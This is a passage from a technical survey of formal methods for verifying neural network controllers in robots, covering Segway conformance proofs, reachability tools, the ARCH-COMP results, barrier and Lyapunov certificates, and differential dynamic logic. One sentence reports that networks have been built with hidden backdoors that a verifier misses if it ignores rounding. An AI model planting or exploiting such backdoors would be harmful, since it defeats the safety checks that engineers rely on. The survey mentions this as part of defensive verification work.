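If F varies by more than 2ε within a cell, the query fails however good the network is, so a smaller ε needs smaller cells. Suppose P + D = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that with n intervals per input F varies by 1/n within each cell. A tolerance of ε = 0.085 then requires at least 6 intervals per input, while ε = 0.001 requires about 500, or 250,000 cells for two inputs.

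The 2023 paper and the thesis use a looser test, with the lower bound at F(min) − ε and the upper bound at F(max) + ε. A network that passes this test could still be wrong by as much as ε plus the amount that F varies within a cell, a weakness that the 2025 version removes.

### The Segway result

Attala and colleagues applied the method to the angle network with inputs between 0 and 1, 100 intervals per input and δ = 10⁻⁶. They report a tolerance of ε = 0.085.

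They do not give the total number of queries. For two inputs, the thesis counts one condition for every pair of intervals, so 100 intervals per input give 100 × 100 = 10,000 conditions. Testing on a grid with steps of 0.01 takes about as many tests, but the queries also cover the space between the grid points. The number of queries grows as fast as the number of tests with each further input.

The tolerance is fairly large, at 8.5% of the full scale. If corrections ranged from −100 to 100, the network could be wrong by 17 units, even when the right correction was zero.

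Little of this is due to the grid. If the formula's output also stays between 0 and 1, P + D is at most 1, and F varies by no more than 0.01 within a cell. A network whose true error never exceeded 0.07 would therefore have passed with a tolerance of just over 0.08. So either the network's true error is about 0.075 or more somewhere, or the network would also have passed with a smaller ε.

The case is also very small. With the weights in the thesis and inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden node's total is always positive, so that node never outputs zero. The whole network then simplifies to

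output = max(0, 0.915 · error + 0.099 · difference − 0.014)

This formula has the same form as the old controller's, with a small offset, and is cut off at zero only in a tiny triangle near the corner where both inputs are zero. Anyone who knew P and D could find the largest error by hand, comparing the two formulas at the corners of the square and the triangle.

The Segway example therefore shows that the steps of the method fit together, but not that the method can handle a network that an engineer couldn't analyse by hand. The theorems apply to fully connected ReLU networks with any number of nodes and layers, but the solver and the grid impose practical limits. Attala and colleagues chose Marabou after comparing it with 13 other tools, and in that comparison it was twice as fast on their set of properties.

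The approach is also aimed at control rather than perception, because it needs an existing controller to compare the network with.

### Gaps between the proof and the running program

The York argument goes from a bound on the network to a claim about the controller, then to one about the software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three-step structure as the natural way to verify any program that contains a network, and points out several places where it can fail.

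One difficulty is that engineers state requirements in physical units such as degrees, while a solver works only with the scaled numbers that go into the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap and note that few tools help to close it. The York conformance theorem includes the scaling in both directions, but the theorem that justifies the Marabou queries assumes that the network and the old controller already use the same range. For the Segway, an engineer therefore still has to check that the conversion between sensor units and the 0-to-1 scale is right.

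Rounding is another problem, because the proofs are about real numbers, while the robot's computer uses floating-point numbers with limited precision. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a guarantee for the real-valued network may fail for the floating-point version, and that other researchers have built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. Even the order of additions can matter, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may round differently, and parallel hardware does not always add in the same order. Attala's result that the order of internal events has no effect on the output therefore holds for the model but not necessarily for a chip.

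For the Segway, the effect is probably negligible. Attala ran Java, C++ and Python versions of the network on 30,000 inputs and found differences of at most 10⁻⁶, far below 0.085. But this is a test rather than a proof, and rounding errors can build up more in a network with many layers.

The solver, Marabou, could also be wrong, but it can produce a certificate for its answer that a simpler program can check. Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Another group has written a slower checker that uses exact arithmetic, in the verified language Imandra. Attala and colleagues suggest that Isabelle could eventually reconstruct the certificates. At the time of their paper, the translation from Circus into the form Isabelle uses for proofs was still in progress and people did some steps by hand, so no machine had yet checked the Segway result as a single proof from beginning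 to end.

### Why the Segway could still fall over

Under these assumptions, the Segway proof shows that the network can replace the old angle controller with an error of at most 0.085 on each correction, without changing the order of events or what the component accepts. It does not show that the Segway stays upright, because it does not account for gravity, the machine's weight or the power of its motors.

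This is partly because the proof only shows that the network conforms to the old controller. If the Segway fell over because the old controller's constants were badly chosen, a conforming network could make it fall over too. Even if the old controller kept the Segway upright, the network might not, because its errors affect the machine in every cycle.

A simplified model shows how an error from the network can lead BalanceSTM to stop the motors. For small angles, the tilt θ obeys θ″ = aθ − u, where a describes how strongly gravity tips the machine over and u is the motors' correction. The old controller sets u = Pθ + Dθ′, which keeps the machine upright if P is greater than a and D is positive. If the network adds a constant error e to u, the tilt settles at an angle of size e/(P − a) instead of at zero. When P − a = 2, the machine leans by half the error. When P − a = 0.1, it leans by ten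 times the error, which may take it out of the recoverable range, where BalanceSTM stops the motors.

Proving conformance is not enough to show that 0.085 is an acceptable tolerance, because that depends on the plant. An error that varies over time could be worse than a constant one, because it might push the machine in time with its own swaying. Attala and colleagues list studying how imprecision spreads as future work, but they have in mind process-algebraic reasoning, which would follow the error through the software rather than through the machine's motion.

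### The argument over hybrid automata

Another approach would be to include the physics from the start in a single hybrid automaton, a type of model that Attala and colleagues contrast with their own method. Each network would then be inside one of the automaton's states.

They prefer to keep the software separate, largely for practical engineering reasons. Roboticists can draw RoboChart diagrams and let tools generate the mathematics. A model of the software alone does not depend on a particular platform, so it can be reused for several robots and used to generate code. A related notation describes the physical robot. Process algebra also naturally describes components that run in parallel and wait for one another, and the theorems allow the use of whichever network solver is best at the time.

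They concede that some work on hybrid automata can verify quantitative properties, which they do not attempt. They think RoboChart could handle such properties in future through its probabilistic semantics. In the 2023 paper, Attala and colleagues similarly contrast their work with research on approximate refinement for continuous systems, and say they are concerned with the network's outputs, not trajectories.

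The case for separation is strongest when the hardware changes. If an engineer fits a heavier battery to the Segway, the conformance proof remains valid because it does not depend on the machine's weight. A proof about a hybrid automaton that included the weight would have to be redone. But the heavier machine might fall over where the lighter one did not, and only the hybrid automaton proof could reveal this. Adding probabilities to the software model would not help, because the model would still not describe how the machine moves.

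## Computing where a robot steered by a network can go

To find out whether the Segway stays upright, an engineer has to analyse the network together with the machine's equations of motion. Reachability analysis does this by starting with the set of all possible initial states, following all the resulting trajectories at once, and checking whether any could enter an unsafe region.

The plant obeys x′ = f(x, u), where x is a list of numbers such as position, speed and tilt, and u is the control input. Every T seconds the software reads x, runs the network N, and sets u = N(x). It then holds u constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold.

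### The loop as a hybrid automaton

The states of a hybrid automaton are usually called modes. The automaton consists of:

- a finite set of modes and a list of continuous variables
- for each mode, the differential equations that the variables obey and a condition that must hold for the system to stay there
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (when the system may take it) and a reset (which variables get new values)
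- a starting mode and a set of starting values.

The sampled loop needs only one mode. Its variables are x, u and a clock c, with x′ = f(x, u), u′ = 0 and c′ = 1. The system may stay in the mode while c ≤ T. A single transition, with guard c = T, leads from the mode back to itself and resets u to N(x) and c to 0. The corridor robot would need at least two modes, because driving straight and turning have different equations.

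*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing the exact reachable set of this kind of automaton is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, the robot does too.

### One control period

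Most tools repeat the same steps in each control period:

1. Enclose all states possible at the start of the period in a set X.
2. Push X through the network, layer by layer, to get a set U that contains N(x) for every x in X.
3. Integrate the differential equation over the sets. The result, called a flowpipe, contains every solution that starts in X with a constant input from U, at every instant of the period.
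4. Check whether the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe region.
5. Use the flowpipe's states at the end of the period as the next X.

If X contains every state the robot can be in at the start of a period, the next X contains every state it can be in at the end. By induction, no trajectory leaves the enclosure. The flowpipe also covers the time between readings, when the robot could clip the corner of an obstacle that it was clear of at both readings.

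POLAR-Express, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, also propagates the sets through the steps that convert sensor data from physical units to the network's scale and convert the network's outputs back into physical commands. The Segway proof did not cover these conversions, leaving the engineer to check them.

### A worked example with intervals

Suppose a robot drives up to a line on the floor and must not cross it. Its distance from the line is x metres, so the unsafe region is x < 0. The control input is its velocity, x′ = u, and the network is as small as possible:

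N(x) = −max(0, x)

The robot thus approaches the line at 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and slows down as it gets closer. The software runs the network every 0.5 s, and the robot starts between 1 and 1.2 m from the line.

With intervals, X = [1, 1.2]. The hidden node leaves this unchanged and the output weight of −1 negates it, so U = [−1.2, −1]. During the period, x(t) = x(0) + u·t. At the end, the lower bound on x is 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4 and the upper bound is 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The flowpipe for the whole period, [0.4, 1.2], doesn't overlap the unsafe region, so the robot is safe so far. The next period starts from [0.4, 0.7].

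The true result is easy to find here. A robot at x moves toward 0 at speed x for half a second and ends at 0.5x, so its distance from 0 halves every period.

| After period | True distances (m) | Interval enclosure (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.475 |

In the third period the enclosure crosses the line, although the robot never does. The tool can only answer "unknown".

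The error arises because the interval calculation does not track which command belongs to which position. The value 0.4 comes from pairing a starting position of 1 m with the speed commanded at 1.2 m, which never happens. Each period, the true range halves in width, while the enclosure grows to 1.5 times its previous width.

One remedy is to split the starting interval and analyse each piece separately. In this example, each additional period requires pieces one third as wide. Ten periods, or 5 seconds of driving, would require about 5,900 equal pieces. With n state variables, splitting each range into k parts gives kⁿ pieces.

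### Star sets and Taylor models

A better remedy keeps the link between position and command. If the starting distance is x = 1.1 + 0.1a, where a is any number from −1 to 1, then the command is −1.1 − 0.1a, with the same a. The distance after one period is 0.55 + 0.05a, which gives exactly the true range of 0.5 to 0.6.

This expression is a simple star set. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines a star by a centre, a list of basis vectors, and a predicate that restricts the coefficients of those vectors. Here the centre is 1.1, the only basis vector is 0.1, and the predicate is −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. Star sets are the main representation in the tool presented in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

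Stars suit ReLU networks because each node is linear on either side of zero. If a node's input is 0.1 + 0.3a, it is negative when a < −1/3 and positive when a > −1/3. The exact method splits the star into two, one for each case, and adds the matching condition on a to each star's predicate. The number of stars can double at every such node. An approximate method instead keeps one slightly larger star.

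Tran and colleagues compared these options on a safety property of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, without a plant. The exact method settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds, and the approximate method settled 29 in 52 seconds. Zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients each vary freely between −1 and 1, settled two in 3 seconds.

Taylor models can also describe curved relationships. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. In POLAR-Express, the polynomial gives the robot's state as a function of time and its starting state. For the robot approaching the line, the first period's model is (1.1 + 0.1a)(1 − t) with no remainder. The remainder is usually not zero, because most plants are nonlinear.

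A ReLU node also adds to the remainder when its input can have either sign. If the input runs from −1 to 1, the simplest Taylor model replaces max(0, x) with the line 0.25 + 0.5x and a remainder of ±0.25. Many polynomials can approximate a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the closest fit does not always give the smallest remainder. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the polynomial with the smaller approximation error produces a remainder of about ±0.047 after it is combined with the incoming set, compared with ±0.025 for the other polynomial. POLAR-Express therefore tries two kinds of polynomial and keeps the better result.

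| | Star sets | Taylor models |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Linear combinations of basis vectors, with a predicate | A polynomial plus a remainder interval |
| Exact for | ReLU networks with linear plants in discrete time | Polynomial relationships up to the chosen degree |
| Nonlinear plants | NNV switches to zonotopes for the plant | The same representation covers plant and network |
| Main cost | Many stars if the method splits at each node | Polynomials in many variables |

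### Why a safe robot can come back as "unknown"

Better representations slow the growth of the error but rarely stop it, because each period adds a little to the remainder, which then passes through the network and the plant again in the next period.

Enclosing a set in a box can inflate it, even after a pure rotation. If a tool turns a square by 45 degrees and encloses it in an upright box, the box's sides are √2 times as long as the square's. If the tool repeats this on each new box, then after eight turns the real square is back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long. POLAR-Express reduces this growth, called the wrapping effect, by storing a sequence of linear steps inside the network as one step and computing the box only at the end.

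Polynomial approximations can also be inaccurate over wide input sets. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that a Taylor expansion of the sigmoid around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero. On the range −4 to 4, a degree-10 expansion is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function across the whole range rather than at one point, is wrong by at most 0.00044.

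Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials were compared on two oscillating systems, one of which has a sigmoid that switches its damping between two levels. Each system had to stay within given limits for 100 steps and finish close to the centre. All 50,000 simulated runs were safe. With Taylor polynomials of degree 4, the enclosures diverged at steps 17 and 21, so the method returned "unknown" for both systems. With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, the otherwise identical method proved both safe.

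The improvement is useful but modest. On most of the non-polynomial test systems, the widest starting set the method could handle grew by 2% to 22%, and by up to 67% for one group of network controllers. The proofs also cover only a step-by-step numerical version of each system, so they leave out the motion between steps and the numerical integration error.

Xie and Alanwar stress that "unknown" does not indicate whether a system is safe, since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures. When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, NNV simulates the system from random starting states. It returns "unsafe" if any simulation leads to a violation and "unknown" otherwise.

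A "safe" answer covers only the periods that the tool has computed. If the analysis stops after 50 periods of 0.1 s, the robot might still hit something at 5.1 s. The guarantee extends to all later times if the enclosure at the end of some period lies entirely inside the enclosure from an earlier one, and neither the plant nor the unsafe region changes with time. The robot then can't reach any state outside the enclosures already checked. An enclosure that keeps growing never fits inside an earlier one, so its guarantee can't be extended this way.

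### Timed requirements in signal temporal logic

Reachability tools need a precise statement of what the robot must do and when. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express this by adding real numbers and time intervals to the temporal logic for events. Its basic statements are threshold comparisons such as distance ≥ 0.5. G[a,b] means "at every time from a to b", and F[a,b] means "at some time from a to b". STL also has the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

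The corridor robot needed up to 0.2 s before its brakes acted and 0.5 s to stop from 2 m/s. The claim that it always comes to rest in time after getting within 0.9 m of an obstacle is

G (distance ≤ 0.9 → F[0, 0.7] speed ≤ 0)

Unlike the earlier formula G (obstacle → F stop), this one is false if the software sends the stop command but the brakes are too weak.

STL also has a numerical measure called robustness, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For G[0,6] (distance ≥ 0.5), robustness is the smallest distance during the six seconds minus 0.5. A robot whose smallest distance is 0.62 m has a robustness of 0.12. A smallest distance of 0.45 m gives −0.05, and the negative value means the robot violates the requirement. A program that searches for violations can use robustness to measure whether it is getting closer to one.

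To prove a "G" formula like this one, a tool checks that every part of the flowpipe within the time interval meets the condition. For an "F" formula, the simplest method is to find a moment when the whole enclosure lies in the goal. This test is stricter than the formula, which allows different runs to reach the goal at different moments.

### The 2026 competition results

The ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) runs a yearly friendly competition with a category for plants controlled by neural networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware:

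- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients can also appear in products and powers.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and it assumes that the network acts continuously rather than once per period.

| Benchmark | Controller's layers | Time covered | Result |
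|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 20 nodes | 5 s | All four tools verify it |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers | 5 s or 20 s | Verified for all three controllers |
| Unicycle-type vehicle | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools verify it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 | 10 s | Holds from some starting climb rates, fails from others |
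| Attitude control of a rigid body | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 3 s | Three tools verify it |
| Quadrotor | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach verify it |
| Robot navigation | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Verified for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s | Unsolved |

In the aircraft benchmark, the tools checked only fixed rules for how the pilot responds to advice, not every response the pilot might choose. The remaining four benchmarks are a single pendulum, a double pendulum, an airplane, and a pole balanced on a cart. The tools found runs in which the airplane and one of the two double-pendulum controllers violate their requirements.

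The navigation benchmark shows how much the training method can affect the difficulty of verifying a controller. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle, and must be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second of the same size was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the second. CROWN-Reach verified both, splitting the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

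The quadrotor has 12 state variables and must rise to a height of about 1 m and stay there. Its starting position and velocity can each vary by ±0.4 in every direction. CORA verified this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the variation was ±0.004, which is a hundredth of the range in each of six dimensions and therefore a trillionth of the volume.

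Docking, by contrast, is hard because the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the boundary of the unsafe region curved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a solution to this nonlinear requirement. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft meets the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities.

For the pole on a cart, the network runs every 0.02 s, or 500 times in the 10-second run. The cart and pole must stay within 0.001 of their target values for the last two seconds. Only CORA verified this, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set's volume.

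Assumptions about sampling can change a verdict. With the network running once per period, three tools proved the single pendulum safe. Under its assumption of continuous control, immrax found a violation. Neither answer is a mistake, since they concern different systems, but only the first matches software that runs in cycles. (For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in a table and as verified in the text.)

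Whether a controller is found safe also depends on the plant model. In 2020, Tran and colleagues analysed a cruise controller whose network learned from a linear model without friction. On that model, the controller kept a safe distance if the car in front was travelling at 29 to 30 m/s when it braked, but not if that car was travelling below 27 m/s. When they added a small friction term to the model, the controller was unsafe in every case they tried. The 2026 cruise-control benchmark includes the same term, but its front car brakes less sharply and starts further ahead.

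The verdicts have barely changed since the previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which used the same 12 benchmarks and had a fifth participant, NNV. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for one double pendulum. No controller has more than a thousand nodes or 12 inputs, so these results provide little evidence about networks that read camera images.

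### Barrier certificates

The robot approaching the line is safe forever, and proving it takes one line of algebra: if x ≥ 0, then 0.5x ≥ 0. The condition x ≥ 0 is an invariant. Barrier certificates extend this idea to systems where the invariant is harder to find. (Differential dynamic logic, which *Vancomycert* (2026) discusses alongside them, is another way to get past a finite time horizon.)

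A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state. In discrete time, with x⁺ as the state one period after x, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The robot starts where B ≤ 0 and no step can take it out of that region, so it is never in an unsafe state at a sampling time. For the robot approaching the line, B(x) = −x works. The engineer must separately check the motion within each period, which is simple here because the robot moves in a straight line between two safe positions.

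If the controller acts continuously, the third condition becomes

∇B(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The left side is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. B must be falling at the edge of the safe region, so the trajectory turns back inside.

A proof for continuous control doesn't automatically cover a sampled controller. With continuous control, the example robot obeys x′ = −x and never crosses the line. If the software ran the network only every 1.5 s, a robot at 1 m would drive at 1 m/s for 1.5 s and end up half a metre past the line.

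### Lyapunov functions

Staying out of an unsafe region isn't enough for the Segway, which should also return to upright after a push. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate for this. If x* is the desired state, and S is a region around it that the system never leaves, then V must satisfy

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S
- V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a positive constant.

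Like stored energy draining away, V loses at least a fraction κ of its value in every period, so under the usual continuity conditions the state approaches x*. All of S then belongs to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to x*. For the robot approaching the line, V(x) = x² works from 0 to 1.2 m with κ = 0.75, because halving x each period divides V by four.

The region S has to be invariant, and V can help define it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, takes S to be the states in a box around x* where V is below some level ρ. Since V falls at each step, it is also below ρ at the next state. The engineer still has to make sure that the next state is in the box.

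### Learning and checking a certificate

People can rarely guess a certificate for a network controller by hand, so they often train a second network to serve as B or V. Training penalises the certificate at sampled states where it breaks a condition, and can adjust the controller at the same time. A solver then looks for any state, sampled or not, that violates a condition. If it finds such a counterexample, the engineer adds it to the training data and trains again. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) traces this use of counterexamples to early work on neural barrier certificates.

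The check resembles the Marabou queries for the Segway network, but the formula now includes the plant. It covers every state in a region but only a single step, so errors don't build up from one period to the next. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes such a check using the verifier α,β-CROWN, which first computes bounds on the Lyapunov conditions over the whole box. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box and tries again on each part. Boxes near x* need the tightest bounds because V and its decrease both approach zero there. A search over ρ then finds the largest region that passes.

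A barrier certificate B that is itself a ReLU network causes a further difficulty in continuous time. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that B has kinks where ∇B does not exist, so the ordinary derivative condition does not apply there. A verifier can treat each linear region separately, but it must also handle the points on the boundary B = 0 where regions meet.

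If the check fails, the robot may still be safe, since a different certificate might pass. The computation needed for checking also rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving a box once in every dimension gives 4 pieces for a two-variable pendulum and 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12 variables. Many methods use SMT solvers, general-purpose tools for logical and arithmetic constraints, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that these scale poorly to deep networks. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use a monitor that checks the certificate during operation, only for states the robot could reach soon, which avoids checking the whole region in advance.

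## Proving safe motion for unlimited time with differential dynamic logic

A barrier certificate can prove that a robot stays safe forever, but its conditions include the network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to check the certificate again and may need a new one. In another approach, the engineer first uses a given machine's differential equations to prove that a whole range of control actions is safe. This proof doesn't assume a particular controller, so it doesn't include the network. A solver then checks that the network always picks an action from that range, which it can do without the differential equations.

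Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for the first part. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL, so a person guides the proof and the software checks each step.

### Hybrid programs

In dL, a hybrid program describes the robot and its surroundings. It looks like ordinary code, except that some of its steps are differential equations. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, list seven building blocks:

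| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | Sets x to any real number |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true and discards the run if it is false |
| `{x′ = e & Q}` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | Runs α and then β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

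Several of these have more than one possible outcome. Engineers use them for things nobody can predict, such as what an obstacle will do, and for choices the proof should leave open, such as which speed the controller picks.

The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α. A differential equation may stop at any moment, so [α]φ requires φ to hold at every instant of the motion, not just at the end of each control cycle. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run.

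If none of a controller's actions passes its test `?Q`, every run aborts there, and [α]φ is true because there is no completed run in which to check φ. (Comparing traces in CSP has a similar weakness.) The engineer should therefore also show that the controller always has an action that passes.

### A car that must stay at a positive position

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately simple car. It moves along a line, its position is p, and the controller sets its velocity v directly. The controller runs at least every T seconds and has to keep p above zero:

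```
ctrl  = v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)
plant = t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

The controller may choose any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. With p = 1 m and T = 0.5 s, it may choose any velocity above −2 m/s. For example, v = −1 m/s is acceptable because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but v = −3 m/s is not, because 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The safety claim is

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

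where ∧ means "and". The proof is by induction on the number of cycles, with p > 0 as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start by assumption. In each cycle, the car's position after t seconds is p + v·t, which lies between p and p + T·v because t is at most T. Both of those are positive, the first by the invariant and the second by the controller's test. So the invariant holds throughout the cycle, and the next cycle starts from a positive position again.

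The argument holds for any number of cycles, and no error builds up because it doesn't involve calculating the car's position. It also holds for every positive T and for a controller that runs at irregular intervals.

The program *ctrl* is a control envelope, which describes all the actions proved safe in each state. A broader envelope is more useful because more controllers satisfy it.

A car with realistic brakes needs a more complicated envelope. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a cruise controller that follows a car driving at constant speed. If d is the gap, c the closing speed and B the braking power, the main part of the invariant is

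d ≥ c²/(2B)

This is the braking distance from the corridor example, now applied to two moving cars. The envelope always includes full braking. The car may keep its speed for another cycle only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance afterwards (d − T·c > c²/(2B)). A longer condition covers all other accelerations.

Suppose B = 4 m/s², T = 0.5 s and the car is closing at 6 m/s, so it needs 4.5 m to brake. At a gap of 10 m it may keep its speed for one cycle, since the gap would shrink to 7 m. It may not do so for a second cycle, because that would leave only 4 m, which is less than it needs to brake.

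### Earlier proofs for ground robots

Researchers produced proofs of this kind for robots before anyone combined them with neural networks. Mitsch and colleagues started from the dynamic window algorithm, a method for avoiding obstacles, and identified conditions under which a broad class of similar algorithms is safe. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

Besides static and passive safety, they proved the stronger property of passive friendly safety. A robot with only passive safety can stop directly in front of a vehicle that has no room left to brake. A passive friendly robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to avoid the collision. The proof needs both kinds of formula because the robot must be able to stop on every run, while the obstacle needs at least one run on which it can stop. Passive safety assumes that the robot has a value only for the obstacles' maximum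 speed, but passive friendly safety assumes that it also has values for their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time.

Other versions allow for sensors that don't cover the robot's whole surroundings, bounded errors in measured position and speed, and motors that don't deliver exactly the commanded acceleration. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach a goal and get through an intersection, which the safety properties alone do not guarantee.

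### From an envelope to an arithmetic condition

A control envelope is a program in dL, but the robot's controller may be C code or a neural network. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method connects the two by deriving a formula about the variables' values before and after the controller runs, written x and x⁺. The formula is true when the envelope could also have changed x to x⁺.

For the simple car, the step `v := *` can produce any number, including the v⁺ that the real controller chose. The test then requires p + T·v⁺ > 0. No step in the envelope changes the position, so p⁺ must equal p. The resulting condition is

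p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0

together with a requirement that the clock restarts at zero. The programs and differential equations have gone, and only arithmetic remains. Because ModelPlex derives the condition with the proof rules of dL, any action that satisfies it has the envelope's safety guarantee.

Software can evaluate this condition in every cycle while the robot runs. A verifier can also check it in advance for every input the controller could receive.

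### The condition as a specification for a network

VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues propose, takes the second route. Its specification for a network is that in every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the ModelPlex condition. For the simple car, this is

p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0

where v⁺ is the network's output for input p.

The network N(x) = −max(0, x), which drove a robot toward a line on the floor, is a good test because interval analysis could not prove it safe. If the position p is positive, the network sets v⁺ = −p. With T = 0.5 s, p + T·v⁺ = p − 0.5p = 0.5p, which is positive, so the robot never crosses the line, however long it drives. With T = 1.5 s, the result is −0.5p, so the network fails the specification at every positive position.

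The specification only has to hold inside the invariant, so the network's behavior outside it, such as after a crash, doesn't matter. The car starts inside the invariant, and an action that satisfies the condition keeps it there until the next cycle, when the network chooses again.

To make this argument precise, Teuber and colleagues define the network's nondeterministic mirror, a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no state in the invariant where the network breaks the condition, the original safety claim still holds when the mirror replaces the envelope. The proof is by refinement, since the envelope allows everything the mirror does within the invariant. This avoids reasoning about the mirror in KeYmaera X, which would be infeasible for a network with hundreds of nodes.

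The York proof for the Segway did not establish whether the machine could tolerate the network's error. In VerSAILLE, the plant determines which actions the network may take, so this question does not arise. The network doesn't have to imitate an existing controller and can take any action within the envelope, for example to save energy or give passengers a smoother ride.

### Polynomials and NCubeV

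The simple car's specification is linear, so most network verifiers can check it. The cruise controller's specification contains the square of the closing speed and other products involving the network's output. It also uses "and" and "or" to combine the different conditions for braking, keeping speed and accelerating. Standard verifiers such as Marabou accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical form.

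SMT solvers accept polynomials, but they did poorly when Teuber and colleagues tried several on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLU nodes. Z3 gave up after 510 seconds with the answer "unknown", and dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT had no answer after 12 hours. The team's own tool, NCubeV, combines both kinds of solver:

1. It encloses each polynomial between bounds made of linear pieces.
2. It divides the input space into pieces that do not overlap and writes one linear query for each.
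3. An ordinary verifier, nnenum, searches each piece for violations. It returns whole regions of inputs, and within each region the network is a single linear formula.
4. Z3 checks the original polynomials in each region, using the linear formula in place of the network, and discards the region if it contains no real violation.

In one illustration of the first step, the paper replaces the braking distance with a staircase. For speeds from 0 to 100 and B = 100, the staircase requires a gap of 12.5 at speeds up to 50, and a gap of 50 above that. At speed 60 the true braking distance is 18, so a gap of 20 is enough, but the staircase requires 50. Such approximations can produce false alarms, which the fourth step removes.

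The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one airborne network, NCubeV needed about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints.

The problems that Z3 solves in the fourth step have only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of its number of nodes. Because this step is exact, NCubeV is complete for piecewise linear networks on a bounded input range. Given enough time, it always finds a real violation or proves that none exists, whereas a reachability tool may return "unknown".

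NCubeV took 47 to 300 seconds to analyze the cruise-control networks. It found that the 256-node network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and one of them led to a crash in simulation. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting some training runs in the unsafe regions. NCubeV verified the new version everywhere except at very small gaps, where Teuber and colleagues suggest using a backup controller that brakes.

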